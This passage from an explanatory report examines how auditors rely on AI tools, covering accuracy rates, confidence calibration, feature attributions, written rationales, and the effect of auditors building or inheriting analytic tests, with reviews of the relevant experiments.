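An auditor who knows only the overall 95% has little reason to prefer accepting everything over testing everything, because the costs are nearly equal. An auditor who knows the separate rates can accept the all-clears on routine journals and test the unusual ones, for a total cost of 260. If the team has time to test only 100 journals, testing a random selection will catch about five of the 50 mistakes, while testing the unusual journals will catch 40.

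The overall rate also depends on the client. If 400 of another client's 1,000 cleared journals were unusual, the same tool with the same weaknesses would be right only 83% of the time. An auditor who expected 95% there would be using the first client's rate.

Firms should give auditors separate accuracy rates for alarms and all-clears, as well as for different kinds of journal. In a ledger where 20 of 1,000 journals are misstated, a tool that clears everything is 98% accurate but finds none of the misstatements. Firms also need the false-positive rate, the share of correct journals that the tool wrongly flags, to estimate how much needless work its alarms will create.

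Choosing the types is difficult. The type that the tool handles poorly may not look odd, as with the consistently misposted entries in the FRC's example. Narrow types also leave few checked items in each, which makes the rates imprecise. A firm may do better with three or four broad types that auditors can recognize immediately than with 30 precise ones.

Neither the game-show experiment nor the house-valuation experiment tested rates of this kind, but there is indirect support for them. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a finding by Vasconcelos and colleagues that people made better decisions about relying on an AI when explanations showed where and why it might fail than when they gave generic reasons for its answers. That study tested explanations, not error rates, but both direct attention to the items where the tool is weak.

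### Confidence for each output

A confidence score gives each output its own estimated chance of being right. The auditor can use these scores to see which of the unusual journals most need testing. With the costs above, accepting an all-clear that has a chance q of being wrong costs 20q on average, and testing it costs 1 − q. The two are equal when q is 1/21, or about 4.8%, so the auditor should accept an all-clear only if its confidence score is above about 95%.

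That rule works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that outputs with a score of 97% are right about 97% of the time. Suppose 100 all-clears carry that score but only 90 are right. An auditor who follows the rule accepts them all, at a cost of 200, when testing them would have cost 90. *AI, Take the Wheel* notes that modern neural networks are often poorly calibrated, with some high-confidence predictions wrong and some low-confidence ones right. A firm should therefore check the scores against known outcomes for each type of item before showing them to auditors, since scores that are right on average can still be too high for unusual journals.

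For a valuation, a range serves the same purpose as a score. If a program values a patent at €60 million and a client values it at €66 million, the client's figure needs an explanation when the program's likely range is €58 million to €62 million, but does not clearly conflict with a range of €52 million to €68 million. According to the same review, people make better decisions when they see a range as well as a single estimate.

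Experiments outside auditing give mixed results on whether people use confidence scores well. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites medical research in which AI assistance improved diagnoses more when it included confidence scores. In its own question-answering experiment, however, confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to the AI's answer. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) summarizes other studies. Zhang and colleagues found that people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, which is what a firm would want if the scores were calibrated. Rechkemmer and Yin found that stated confidence affected whether people believed an answer was correct, but that the accuracy people had observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted it. Auditors may therefore learn more from working through closed engagements and seeing where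 the tool went wrong than from reading its scores.

Vague expressions of doubt seem to be less useful. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* also describes a study in which hedged wording made people less confident and less likely to accept answers, but no more accurate. A tool that adds "this may be incorrect" to every output doesn't help the auditor tell which outputs are more likely to be wrong.

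Users' opinions of a confidence display are a poor guide to its value. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) compared versions of a prototype with and without a display of uncertainty. Users were more confident in their decisions without the display, but their confidence was not significantly associated with how well they performed the task. The evaluation was small, with 16 users in one of the designs. Still, a firm that chose the version its auditors felt surer using might drop a useful warning.

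### A description of how the tool learns

Many firms will find it easier to describe a tool than to measure its accuracy. They may say that it uses machine learning, adapts to new information or improves over time. In *Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates* (*The Accounting Review*), Ulla and Commerford (2025) studied the effect of such descriptions. Gies Business summarized this research. The details below come from their December 2023 working paper, and the published figures may differ.

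The first experiment had 100 auditors with an average of 7.5 years' experience. Each played the in-charge auditor of an oil and gas company whose patent on drilling technology had lost value. Management had recorded a loss of $13.2 million. The audit firm's valuation program, E-Val, projected slower growth in the patent's revenue and estimated a loss $10.5 million larger. Some auditors read that E-Val's algorithms could adapt and improve over time, and others read that they were fixed.

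The auditors also saw four forecasts of natural gas prices, which affected the patent's value. The forecasts were either close together or far apart, but their average for each year was the same. The auditors then proposed an adjustment between zero and $10.5 million.

In the second experiment, 145 people with business degrees played a company manager valuing the patent. They made an estimate and then received one from E-Val that was always 20% lower, so the researchers could calculate a weight of advice.

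| | Forecasts close together | Forecasts far apart |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' average adjustment, learning algorithm ($ million) | 5.74 | 6.59 |
| Auditors' average adjustment, static algorithm ($ million) | 6.73 | 4.97 |
| Business graduates' weight of advice, learning algorithm | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Business graduates' weight of advice, static algorithm | 0.64 | 0.63 |

Both groups relied more on the learning algorithm than on the static one when the forecasts diverged, but uncertainty affected the two groups differently. Among the auditors, it mainly reduced reliance on the static algorithm, and the increase for the learning algorithm could easily be due to chance (p = 0.44). Among the business graduates, it increased reliance on the learning algorithm and barely changed reliance on the static one. The graduates' questionnaire answers suggest that they became more willing to trust a learning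 algorithm as uncertainty rose.

The evidence from auditors is the weaker of the two. The combined effect of description and uncertainty has a p-value of 0.04 in the researchers' one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.09. When forecasts diverged, the $1.62 million gap between the two descriptions had a one-sided p-value of 0.06. Gas prices also rose sharply while the auditors were taking part in 2021, so the researchers adjusted the results for how closely each auditor had followed the prices.

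The extra reliance may not have been warranted. A program that finds new predictors and changes their weights may well outperform a fixed one when markets shift, and the researchers regard learning algorithms as inherently more capable. But the auditors saw no evidence that this one was more accurate. The researchers deliberately gave both versions the same assurances, including that the firm had tested E-Val and approved it as a source of evidence. The uncertainty in the case was about future gas prices, and learning from past data does not by itself establish which of four conflicting forecasts will prove right.

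The auditors therefore responded to a description of the tool, not a record of its performance. The researchers suggest that adaptive tools could improve auditors' judgments, because auditors otherwise tend to let uncertain estimates pass. That is true if E-Val's lower value was closer to the truth than management's. If management's was closer, the description led auditors to demand an unjustified correction. As in the loan-loss case, nobody knows which value was right, so a firm that advertises a tool's adaptability because of these results may also increase reliance on the tool's mistakes. Gies Business advises firms to be transparent about adaptability, uncertainty and oversight, and accuracy belongs on that list.

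Auditors still benefit from knowing whether a tool learns, because that affects how long its accuracy rate remains valid. A static tool keeps the same weaknesses until somebody changes it, so error rates from last year's engagements still apply if the client's data are similar. If a tool updates itself between interim work in October and year-end work in January, a rate measured in September may no longer apply by January. The firm can freeze the model during an engagement or measure its errors again after each update. In both cases, it should put the date of the last test next to the rate.

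## Explaining a tool's output to auditors

An auditor who knows a tool's accuracy rate knows how often to expect a mistake, but not why the tool flagged a particular journal entry or valued a particular patent so low. Firms add explanations to show the tool's reasons, hoping that auditors will notice when those reasons are bad.

An explanation of a tool's output can take three forms. An explanation of method and assumptions describes how a program or specialist reached an estimate and what they assumed, such as a growth rate. A feature attribution shows how much each input contributed to a single score. A written rationale is a prose argument for the output, often written by a language model. Researchers have tested the three on different people and tasks, and auditors can check different things in each.

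### What a feature attribution accounts for

Suppose a model scores journal entries from 0 to 1 for risk, and one scores 0.50, high enough to require follow-up. The tool displays this attribution.

| Part of the score | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Base score (the average for the ledger) | 0.05 |
| Posted on a Sunday | +0.30 |
| Unusual pairing of accounts | +0.20 |
| Entered by a regular preparer | −0.05 |
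| Total | 0.50 |

Most such tools calculate the contributions as Shapley values, which come from a method in game theory for sharing a joint gain among players. The software starts from the base score, reveals the entry's inputs one at a time, and records how much the expected score changes at each step. The change from revealing an input can depend on which inputs came before it, so the software averages that change over every possible order.

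Suppose the regular preparer lowers the score by 0.05 no matter when the software reveals that detail. From a starting score of 0.05, the Sunday posting alone would raise the score to 0.20, the account pairing alone would raise it to 0.10, and the two together would raise it to 0.55.

| Order | Step for Sunday posting | Step for account pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday posting first | +0.15 | +0.35 |
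| Account pairing first | +0.45 | +0.05 |
| Average | +0.30 | +0.20 |

A Sunday posting adds only 0.15 by itself, and most of the score comes from the combination. An auditor who sees +0.30 might wrongly conclude that the model treats Sunday postings as very suspicious.

The contributions also depend on what the software compares the entry with. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of the Shapley calculation, which differ in how they fill in the inputs not yet revealed. If the software compared this entry only with other Sunday journals, the base would be 0.20, the Sunday posting would add nothing, the pairing would add 0.35 and the preparer would still subtract 0.05, again giving 0.50. Both attributions describe the same model correctly, but an auditor who read this one would probably begin with the accounts rather than the posting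 date.

Neither attribution shows that the entry is wrong. The contributions add up to the score whether or not the score is right, and the calculation uses no invoices or contracts. The year-end close may have fallen on a weekend, and the odd pairing may be a proper correction of an earlier error. A false entry that a regular preparer posts on a Tuesday to the usual accounts would get a low score, and its contributions would add up just as well.

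An auditor can still use the attribution to decide what to check. If the entry has a Sunday date only because the client's server runs on another time zone, the main reason for the alarm no longer holds. The pairing should have a supporting document. The team in the FRC's imaginary firm used its attribution this way.

### Explaining the method and assumptions

Auditors who use valuation specialists receive a memo on the work, and earlier research suggests that they tend to scan it for the conclusion. Commerford and Holman reasoned that when a memo gives little detail, auditors judge it by its source, trusting a human expert and discounting a computer. With more detail, they might judge the evidence itself.

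The test involved 98 audit managers with about seven years' experience on average. Each played the manager on the audit of AG Insurance, a fictional property and casualty insurer, and reviewed its reserve for claims. People who travel more have more accidents, so the reserve depended on how far travel would recover after the pandemic. Management expected travel to stay 16% below its historical level because habits such as working from home would last. The audit firm's specialist expected it to be only 10% below. Management's reserve was $560 million and the specialist's estimate was $588 million, so the firm's own evidence indicated that the reserve was $28 million too low, which was more than the materiality threshold.

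Half of the managers read that the estimate came from the firm's internal valuation group, and the other half read that it came from the firm's AI system. Every memo described the actuarial technique and the 10% assumption. The detailed version added five reasons for expecting travel to recover. One was that public transport use was 35% below normal, which suggested that more people were driving. Another was that daily air travelers had risen from about 109,000 in April 2020 to about 1.2 million in March 2021.

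| Average proposed adjustment ($ million) | Brief memo | Detailed memo |
|---|---|---|
| Human specialists | 19.20 | 15.74 |
| AI system | 12.76 | 16.66 |

With the brief memo, managers proposed $6.44 million less when the evidence came from the AI system (p = 0.02, one-sided). The seniors showed the same aversion in the loan-loss experiment. With the detailed memo, managers proposed $0.92 million more with the AI evidence, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.76).

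Almost half of that change came from lower reliance on the human specialists. The detailed memo raised the average adjustment by $3.90 million for the system and lowered it by $3.46 million for the specialists, so the overall average rose only slightly, from $15.98 million to $16.24 million. A firm that judged the memo only by the gap between human and machine would count its managers' lower reliance on its own specialists as a success. That lower reliance was helpful if $588 million was too high but harmful if it was right.

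The statistical evidence that detail changed anything is weak. The rise for the system has a one-sided p-value of 0.10 and the fall for the specialists one of 0.13, and two-sided tests would double both. The test of whether detail affected the two sources differently gives 0.05 one-sided, or about 0.09 two-sided. The researchers rely mainly on another test, with p = 0.04, but it compares only the two groups that read the brief memo. It therefore supports the finding that managers discounted the system when the memo was brief, but provides little evidence that adding detail helps. The groups had only 23 to 28 managers each, and the analysis included the 18% of managers who misidentified the source of the evidence.

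Reliance on the system may have risen because managers who read its detailed memo agreed more with its assumptions than those who read the brief one. Managers who agreed more also proposed larger adjustments. Detail made no difference to agreement with the human specialists. The researchers conclude that managers with more to think about judge the evidence and not its source. But the source still seems to have affected how managers read the details. Among those given the detailed memo, managers who thought people had written it rated its assumptions as much more subjective than managers who thought the system had (5.63 against 4.29 on a seven-point scale), although the assumptions were identical.

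Some of the added reasons were also poor. One was that park visits peaked in July 2020 at about 64% above a January and February baseline, but parks are busier every summer. Another was based on air travel, which is weak evidence about car accidents. A manager who noticed this would have had good reason to rely on the memo less, and detail is useful partly because it lets readers find such faults. Commerford and Holman's abstract gave the same overall result when they presented the study in October 2022 as *Tell Me More?*.

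### Attributions and the quality of decisions

Because nobody knows the right reserve for AG Insurance, the experiment cannot show whether explanations improve decisions. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues used cases with known outcomes, including credit applications and real financial transactions. Their 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 reviews, each time seeing a model's score and deciding whether there was a risk. Some reviews had no explanation, while the others had a bar chart of contributions to the score and short verbal reasons, calculated with one of the eight versions of Shapley values.

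The effects are odds ratios, where 1 means the explanation made no difference and 1.5 would turn an even chance into a 60% chance. For accuracy, the ratios ran from 0.76 to 1.19, and none was reliably different from 1. For confidence, all eight were above 1, and three, between 1.49 and 1.58, were reliably so. Some explanations therefore made analysts more confident in their decisions without reliably making those decisions more accurate.

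The accuracy estimates are imprecise. The odds ratio for the most favorable version could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.8 to 1.7, so an improvement is still possible. But accuracy fell steeply when the model's score was far from the truth, which is where explanations would have to help. Part of that drop may reflect cases that were hard for both people and the model.

Developers often compare attribution methods using technical measures, such as how quickly the model loses certainty when they remove the inputs ranked as most important. The study also found that none of the measures it tested correlated with how clear the analysts found the explanations or how confident they were. Even if a vendor's explanations are faithful to the model, a firm has to test its auditors to find out whether the explanations improve their decisions.

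Explanations may also raise reliance on both right and wrong advice. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026), 200 people recruited online judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000, and could change their answers after seeing an AI's. For 102 of them, the AI's answer came with a feature attribution. The model was 98% accurate on ordinary data, so the researchers altered some inputs until it was right on only half the cars.

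On average, participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one about once each, and from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times, so the AI's advice slightly lowered their accuracy. Those who found the AI more transparent made more switches of both kinds. They also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the result, and people with those two beliefs made more harmful switches, from right to wrong. Among people with similar beliefs, those who found the AI more transparent made fewer harmful switches, but this reduction was smaller than the increase associated with the beliefs.

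The experiment is weaker evidence against explanations than this account suggests. It randomized who saw an attribution but not who found the AI transparent, and people who like a system may both call it clear and follow it. The attribution did make the AI seem more transparent, but its direct correlation with harmful switches was only about 0.1, which could easily arise by chance among 200 people. An AI that is right half the time on a yes-or-no question is no better than a coin toss, and no audit firm would knowingly deploy one. The researchers name financial auditing as a setting where the test should be repeated.

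### Written rationales

A language model can turn a bare recommendation into a fluent argument within seconds. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) studied the effect of such arguments on 228 evaluators, who screened 48 innovations and made 3,002 decisions. Some worked without AI, some saw only an AI's recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

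According to the conference abstract by Lane and colleagues, both groups with AI did better than the group without it. Adding a rationale to the AI's recommendation made evaluators comply more often but did not improve their results. They followed the rationale more when it was persuasive and when its argument was consistent across the criteria, which suggests that they took a coherent story as a sign of sound judgment.

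*AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary of the research by the consultancy Okoone, is less favorable and says that adding the rationale removed the benefit of the bare recommendation. In both accounts, the rationale failed to help. The summary also reports that evaluators agreed with the AI about 75% of the time when they saw its advice and 54% when they worked alone. The rationale had the most effect when the AI recommended rejection. Evaluators then let through fewer weak projects but also rejected more that a panel of four experts would have advanced.

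For an auditor, the nearest equivalent of a recommendation to reject is an alarm. Okoone reports that the researchers see a possible use for rationales in fraud detection and compliance, where the benefits of caution may outweigh its drawbacks. The experiment provides no similar support for attaching rationales to all-clears. If a well-written explanation of why a journal entry is ordinary influences auditors just as strongly, it will lead them to leave misstatements in the accounts.

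A long, fluent rationale may reassure people even when its content adds nothing. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested this with a model that forecast a household's weekly electricity use. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, wrote explanations of the forecasts from their feature attributions. The same two models then took the place of human readers and made 2,730 judgments across five tasks.

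The written explanations did not improve the judges' accuracy on any of the five tasks. When estimating how far off each forecast was, for example, the judges chose the right range 41.7% of the time with the attribution and the model's performance figures, and 39.2% of the time when they also had the explanation, a difference well within chance. The judges reported more confidence when they had an explanation, but text with no useful content had a similar effect. The most worrying result for an audit is that judges who read an explanation were less likely to flag a forecast as unreliable when the model had been given abnormal inputs, unlike those it had learned from. The same problem arises with a journal model when a client buys a new business or changes its accounting system.

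Since the judges were programs, the results apply to human auditors only by analogy. They apply more directly to a firm that has one AI system review another's work, but a second experiment with AI reviewers found the opposite effect. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), language models reviewed work on compliance tasks in which the evidence against a wrong answer was always visible. Over 4,551 judgments, elaborate records of the procedure did not make the reviewers miss errors, but they did make some reviewers confidently reject correct work. A firm therefore cannot assume that longer explanations always make reviewers more likely to accept the work.

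### Whether an explanation points to the true problem

An auditor who reads that an unusual pairing of accounts contributed +0.20 to a score will probably look for a problem in those accounts. This helps the auditor only if the inputs that moved the score are where the error lies. Researchers can seldom test this because, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, there is no true attribution to compare the tool's explanation with.

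*Explainability in the Wild or Wild Explanations*, a study from Stanford University's RegLab in collaboration with the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), tested explanation techniques against audit results. The IRS had audited randomly selected taxpayers line by line, so the researchers knew how much each taxpayer had misreported on each line. They took one component of total under-reporting that was a function of those lines, applied the techniques, and checked how well the explanations recovered the misreporting on each line.

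Better models produced better explanations, but even with a theoretically perfect model, the explanations did not accurately capture the true risks. A firm therefore cannot solve the problem just by buying a more accurate model.

For example, suppose a model correctly predicts that a subsidiary's accounts contain a €5 million misstatement, and the attribution rightly gives the most weight to unusually low warranty costs. These are a good clue because the subsidiary has invented some of its sales, and invented products never come back for repair. But an auditor who takes the attribution to show where the misstatement is will test the warranty provision and find nothing wrong, because the error is in revenue. The auditor may then dismiss the alarm as false.

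The researchers also found that estimating the risk of each line directly may be more accurate than using explanations. An audit firm would then use separate models for accounts such as revenue and provisions, instead of a single score that software divides up afterward. The firm would need past engagements with reliable findings for each account, and few firms are likely to have enough confirmed misstatements. Simple rules are not an easy substitute, because the researchers found that they often overlook the complexity of the risk.

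Tax audits are also an imperfect standard of truth. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reports that the IRS adjusts its research audit results for noncompliance that examiners missed, which raises its estimate of individual under-reporting from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. If the audits in the explanation study missed as much, some lines that the explanations seemed to flag wrongly may have been misreported. The study is still the closest test so far of how auditors would use an attribution, because it compares the explanation with what examiners found on each line rather than with a reader's opinion of the explanation.

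### When an explanation can be checked

An auditor can check an explanation if it makes a specific claim about something outside the tool, and if finding that claim false would change what the auditor does next. "Posted on Sunday 28 December by a user who normally enters payroll" meets both conditions, since the auditor can look up the date and the user's other entries. "This entry has several characteristics associated with elevated risk" meets neither. It adds nothing to the score, but the auditor may feel better informed after reading it.

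| Explanation | What the auditor can check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Method and assumptions | Whether outside evidence supports an assumption, such as a forecast of travel | Whether the program applied the method correctly |
| Feature attribution | Whether the inputs are correct, such as the posting date | Whether the entry is misstated, and where |
| Written rationale | Each specific fact that it cites | Whether those facts had anything to do with the output |

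The reason given for a tool's output can be true without helping an auditor decide whether to follow the tool. To help, it must appear more often with right outputs than with wrong ones, or the reverse. A firm can check this on closed engagements. For example, if it followed up 100 alarms and found that 20 were real misstatements, it could sort the alarms by the largest contribution to each score and compare how often each reason appears among the 20 and among the other 80.

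| Largest contribution | Alarms | Misstatements found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual account pairing | 30 | 12 | 40% |
| Sunday posting | 30 | 6 | 20% |
| Anything else | 40 | 2 | 5% |

For this client, an alarm that rests mainly on a Sunday posting is no more likely to be right than the average alarm, while one that rests mainly on the account pairing is twice as likely to be right. Showing the share of alarms that are right for each reason beside the attribution lets the auditor see how the tool's error rate varies with the reason it gives. These rates may not hold for other clients, and those based on few alarms may be unreliable.

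Before adding explanations to a tool, a firm can also test whether its auditors use the content. It can give one group the real explanation, a second group a vague passage of the same length, and a third group the output alone, with seeded errors in all three sets. If the first two groups are equally confident and neither catches more errors than the third, the explanation is only reassuring them. If the group with the real explanation follows more correct outputs and fewer incorrect ones, the explanation is worth the time it takes to read.

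Explanations of all-clears deserve the most suspicion. When a tool flags an entry, the attribution lists unusual features that the auditor can investigate. When it clears an entry, the attribution lists normal features, such as a weekday posting, a regular preparer and a common pairing of accounts. The auditor can confirm all three and still have a false entry, because anyone hiding one would choose a weekday and the usual accounts. A firm will learn more about its tool's all-clears by re-testing a sample, as it did for the diagnosis, than by explaining each one.

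## Involving auditors in how a tool is built or set up

As well as explaining a finished tool to auditors, a firm can involve them earlier by having them choose the data, set the inputs or build the test. Auditors may then take the results more seriously, but they may also be less willing to see faults in their own work.

### How auditors come to feel that a test is theirs

Research on organizations describes three routes to psychological ownership, which Li and colleagues apply to data analytic tests. The first is control over the test, which auditors have when they decide which data to use and how to present them. The second is close knowledge of the test, which they gain by learning where the data came from and how far to trust them. The third is investing their own time and effort, which they do by collecting, checking and charting the data.

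Any one route can create the feeling, and the routes reinforce each other. Control and effort may be the stronger routes because people usually come to know what they control or work on, whereas someone can know a house well, for example, without having built it.

Central analytics teams weaken all three routes. When such a team sends finished charts to an engagement team, the auditor who uses them had no say in the data, spent no time preparing or checking it, and may never have seen the checks. The same happens within an engagement team when one year's senior passes a test on to the next. Seniors in the experiment by Li and colleagues estimated that they had inherited 38% of the data analytics they used.

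Building tests centrally saves time, and the researchers acknowledge that auditors who don't have to build a test might have more attention left for its results. But they expected these auditors to pay less attention to the results, because people tend to feel responsible for what they feel is theirs.

### Building a test or inheriting one

The 173 Dutch senior auditors in the experiment had an average of 4.5 years' experience, and 29% worked for Big 4 firms. The researchers compared four groups, which all worked on the sales of a sporting goods division.

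The 35 builders first wrote down which data they would use, how many years the data would cover and where they would get the data. They then read that they had spent 20 chargeable hours on the work, and drew one Excel chart comparing sales with the previous year's, which showed nothing unusual. The researchers then gave them the same five finished charts as the other groups and asked them to treat the charts as their own.

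Another 34 seniors read that Sam, a fellow senior, had built the charts. A further 70 read the same and also received a memo by Sam on how the charts were developed. The researchers asked about half of these 70 to imagine Sam's stress and uncertainty while doing the work, but merged the two halves because the request made no difference to the results. The last 34 seniors had the underlying data but no charts.

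Extra testing had a price for everyone, because the sales work was about to exceed its budget and the client's filing deadline was close.

| | Built the charts | Inherited the charts | Inherited the charts with a memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose additional testing | 54% | 26% | 34% |
| Planned testing or questions to management about the falling non-financial measures | 20% | 6% | 21% |
| Would tell their manager about the fall | 31% | 21% | 44% |
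| Either of the previous two | 37% | 21% | 47% |

These figures come from the October 2023 working paper. NC State's account of the published article, *Study Finds Blind Spot for Some Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests*, gives the same percentages for additional testing.

The university describes the 54% as auditors who said more work was needed and went to their boss or to company management. The working paper shows a weaker response, with 19 of the 35 builders choosing additional testing but only seven of those 19 describing work or questions aimed at the falling measures. The other 12 planned to test something else, which might not have uncovered invented sales.

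The 28-point gap in additional testing between builders and inheritors is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02, two-sided). The gap in whether auditors raised the fall with anybody is less certain (p = 0.13). Building the charts therefore seems to have made auditors more willing to do extra work, but the evidence that it directed that work to the warning sign is weaker.

The memo closed eight points of the 28-point gap. NC State calls the result substantially better than inheriting without a memo, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21, one-sided), and the groups were too small to rule out no effect or one that closed most of the gap. The memo looks better in the last row of the table. Auditors who had it were more than twice as likely to raise the fall with management or their manager as those who inherited the charts without it (p = 0.01, two-sided), and did so at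 least as often as the builders. Raising the fall is also closer to what a firm wants from a fraud warning than unspecified extra testing. Auditors with the memo spent only about 90 seconds longer on that page.

Among the auditors without charts, 53% raised the fall, compared with 21% of those who inherited the charts (p < 0.01), although the two groups did not differ significantly in how many chose additional testing. Inheriting the charts may therefore have been worse than having none. The auditors without charts spent longer on the information, however, averaging 759 seconds compared with 535 for those who built the charts, and they opened the raw data more often. A firm that replaces its teams' own analysis with charts from a central team may save time but lose some of the follow-up.

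### Why builders acted and inheritors did not

When the researchers asked afterward about inconsistencies in the data, 31% of builders and 29% of inheritors mentioned the falling measures. The groups differed in what they did rather than in what they noticed, which fits the idea that ownership makes people feel responsible.

The auditors' ratings of ownership also support this, but weakly. On a scale from 0 to 10, builders rated their ownership of the charts at 4.7 and inheritors rated theirs at 3.6 (p = 0.06). In a statistical analysis, these ratings accounted for part of the difference in additional testing. But the auditors gave the ratings after making their decisions, so some may have felt that the charts were theirs because they had just decided to act on them.

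Ownership does not explain why the memo helped. The researchers had expected the memo to increase ownership by giving auditors close knowledge of the test, the only route to ownership for someone who inherits one. But auditors with the memo felt no more ownership than those without it, and their estimated ownership was slightly lower. The published article, *Inheriting Versus Developing Data Analytic Tests and Auditors’ Professional Skepticism* (Li, Brazel and colleagues, 2026), attributes both effects to ownership in its abstract, but the working paper supports this only for the effect of building a test.

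The researchers then looked at empathy, theorizing that empathic readers would identify with Sam. Among auditors who scored above average on an empathy questionnaire, 55% of those with the memo raised the fall, compared with 11% of those without it. Among the rest, the figures were 38% and 33%. But only seven of the 34 auditors without a memo raised the fall, two with above-average empathy scores and five from the rest, so the comparison depends on very few people. Asking auditors to imagine Sam's feelings had no effect, which also counts against the theory.

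A simpler possibility is that the memo helped auditors notice non-financial measures by listing them among the data. Of those who read the memo, 46% reported the fall, compared with 29% of those who did not read it (p = 0.12). But the builders had seen the same list and did not notice more. The experiment does not show why the memo had an effect, so a firm cannot yet tell which parts of it matter.

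The drawback of inheriting charts appeared only among auditors with above-average experience of data visualizations. If that pattern is not due to chance, auditors will not outgrow the problem as they get used to such tests. The inherited charts came from Sam, a colleague of equal rank on the same team. Charts from a distant central team might feel even less like the auditor's own, or might carry more authority because specialists made them.

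### Choosing the inputs to an opaque tool

Few auditors will build a machine-learning model, but many could choose some of its inputs. In the doctoral dissertation *The Effect of Opaque Audit Methods and Auditor Ownership on Reliance*, Holmstrom (2021) tested whether choosing inputs affects auditors' reliance on a tool whose workings they cannot see.

The analysis covered 161 auditors from two Big 4 firms, about 80% of them in their first year as seniors. They examined a client's warranty accrual, the amount it sets aside for future repairs and replacements. Each auditor used an independent expectation that was materially higher than the client's figure. Some got it from a predictive model that displayed its inputs and a total but no calculation, and others from an Excel calculation they could follow.

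Some auditors also chose which product factors the method should take into account and explained their choice. The others read that their team had already chosen the factors. The auditors who chose opened the sealed envelope that matched their selection, but the expected cost was the same in every envelope. Everyone then rated, on an 11-point scale, how likely the client's accrual was to be materially misstated. Holmstrom treated a higher rating as a sign of greater reliance on the expectation.

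| Average rating | Team chose the factors | Auditor chose the factors |
|---|---|---|
| All auditors, visible calculation | 5.55 | 5.31 |
| All auditors, opaque model | 5.66 | 5.28 |
| More familiar with warranties, visible calculation | 5.69 | 5.35 |
| More familiar with warranties, opaque model | 4.08 | 5.38 |
| Less familiar with warranties, visible calculation | 5.46 | 5.26 |
| Less familiar with warranties, opaque model | 6.48 | 5.22 |

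Across all the auditors, neither the opaque model nor the choice of factors made a detectable difference. Holmstrom had predicted that auditors would rely less on the opaque model unless they had helped to set it up. That pattern appeared only among auditors who said they were more familiar with warranties. A planned comparison supported it (p = 0.04), but a standard test of whether choosing mattered more with the opaque model did not (p = 0.14). The low rating of 4.08 also comes from only 12 people.

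Auditors who were less familiar with warranties relied less on the opaque model when they chose the factors. Holmstrom suggests that such auditors may not understand the estimate well enough to question a model, and may follow it blindly unless they have to do some of the thinking. Choosing the factors brought both groups' ratings of the opaque model to about the same level as those for the visible calculation.

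If that pattern is real, involvement would raise reliance among auditors who are too suspicious of a tool and lower it among those who are too trusting. But the pattern comes from splitting the participants by experience, and the test of whether familiarity changed the combined effect of opacity and choice was only suggestive (p = 0.085). The experiment also cannot show that the less experienced auditors were too trusting, because nothing in the case made the model's figure wrong.

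Commerford, Eilifsen and colleagues (2024), in *Control issues*, study how providing input affects auditors' reliance on AI for fair-value estimates. Their study involves perceived control and locus of control, which is how far people believe that outcomes depend on their own actions. Auditors with different beliefs might respond differently to the same chance to set an input.

### Whether ownership protects a bad tool

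The theory behind involvement also suggests that it could lead auditors to rely too much on a poor tool. Holmstrom based her prediction on research showing that people judge things more favorably when they own them. She also cites a paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018). According to its title, people will use imperfect algorithms if they can modify them even slightly. Greater use is welcome when the imperfect algorithm is still better than the auditor alone, but when it is worse, being able to adjust it may only make auditors comfortable with its mistakes.

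Suppose an auditor builds a chart of floor space but accidentally includes two warehouses that the client has closed. The chart shows no fall in space, so it wrongly indicates no problem. The auditor knows where the data came from and may be best placed to find the mistake. But having spent 20 hours on the chart, the auditor may look for reasons why the closures don't matter if a colleague mentions them.

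Neither experiment could detect this because, as in the loan-loss case, no auditor saw an output that was known to be wrong. In the sales case, builders were no more confident than inheritors that the charts were reliable (p = 0.61 across the groups), which is slightly reassuring. But their confidence might have differed if something had contradicted the charts.

The risk is smaller for alarms than for all-clears. Suppose a test raises 100 alarms, of which 20 are real, and ownership increases the share that auditors follow up from 26% to 54%, for real and false alarms alike. The team would investigate 28 more alarms, on average 5.6 real ones and 22.4 false ones. If a missed misstatement costs 20 times as much as a needless test, as in the earlier examples, the extra follow-up saves the cost of 112 needless tests and adds about 22. It would be worthwhile as long as a missed misstatement costs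 more than four times as much as a needless test, even though the auditors have become no better at telling real alarms from false ones.

Involving auditors in building a test carries a risk when the test clears items. An auditor who trusts a test because they helped build it will check fewer of the items it clears, and some of those items will be misstated. Until someone measures this effect, a firm can involve auditors in building a test and have a colleague who did not build it re-test a sample of the items it cleared.

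A firm can adapt the sales case to find out which effect is stronger among its own auditors. In one version, the fall in staff and floor space would be genuine. In a second, it would be a data error visible in the raw figures, such as a site missing from the headcount. A third would contain a chart that wrongly shows no fall. Half of the auditors would build part of the test and the other half would receive it ready-made. Involvement helps if the auditors who helped build the test pursue the genuine fall more often than the others without missing more of the errors.

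Asking engagement teams to build everything would give up the benefits of a central team, so most firms will want to divide the work. The central team can write the test and leave some decisions to the auditors who know the client, such as which non-financial measures suit the business or how large a difference requires follow-up. Holmstrom notes that engagement teams know the client's data better than specialists do.

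In both experiments, though, the auditors' choices had no effect on the results they received. In practice, such choices do affect the results, and an auditor who can choose the measures can also remove the one that flags a problem. The team should therefore settle its choices before it sees the output and record any later change.

### What a development memo should contain

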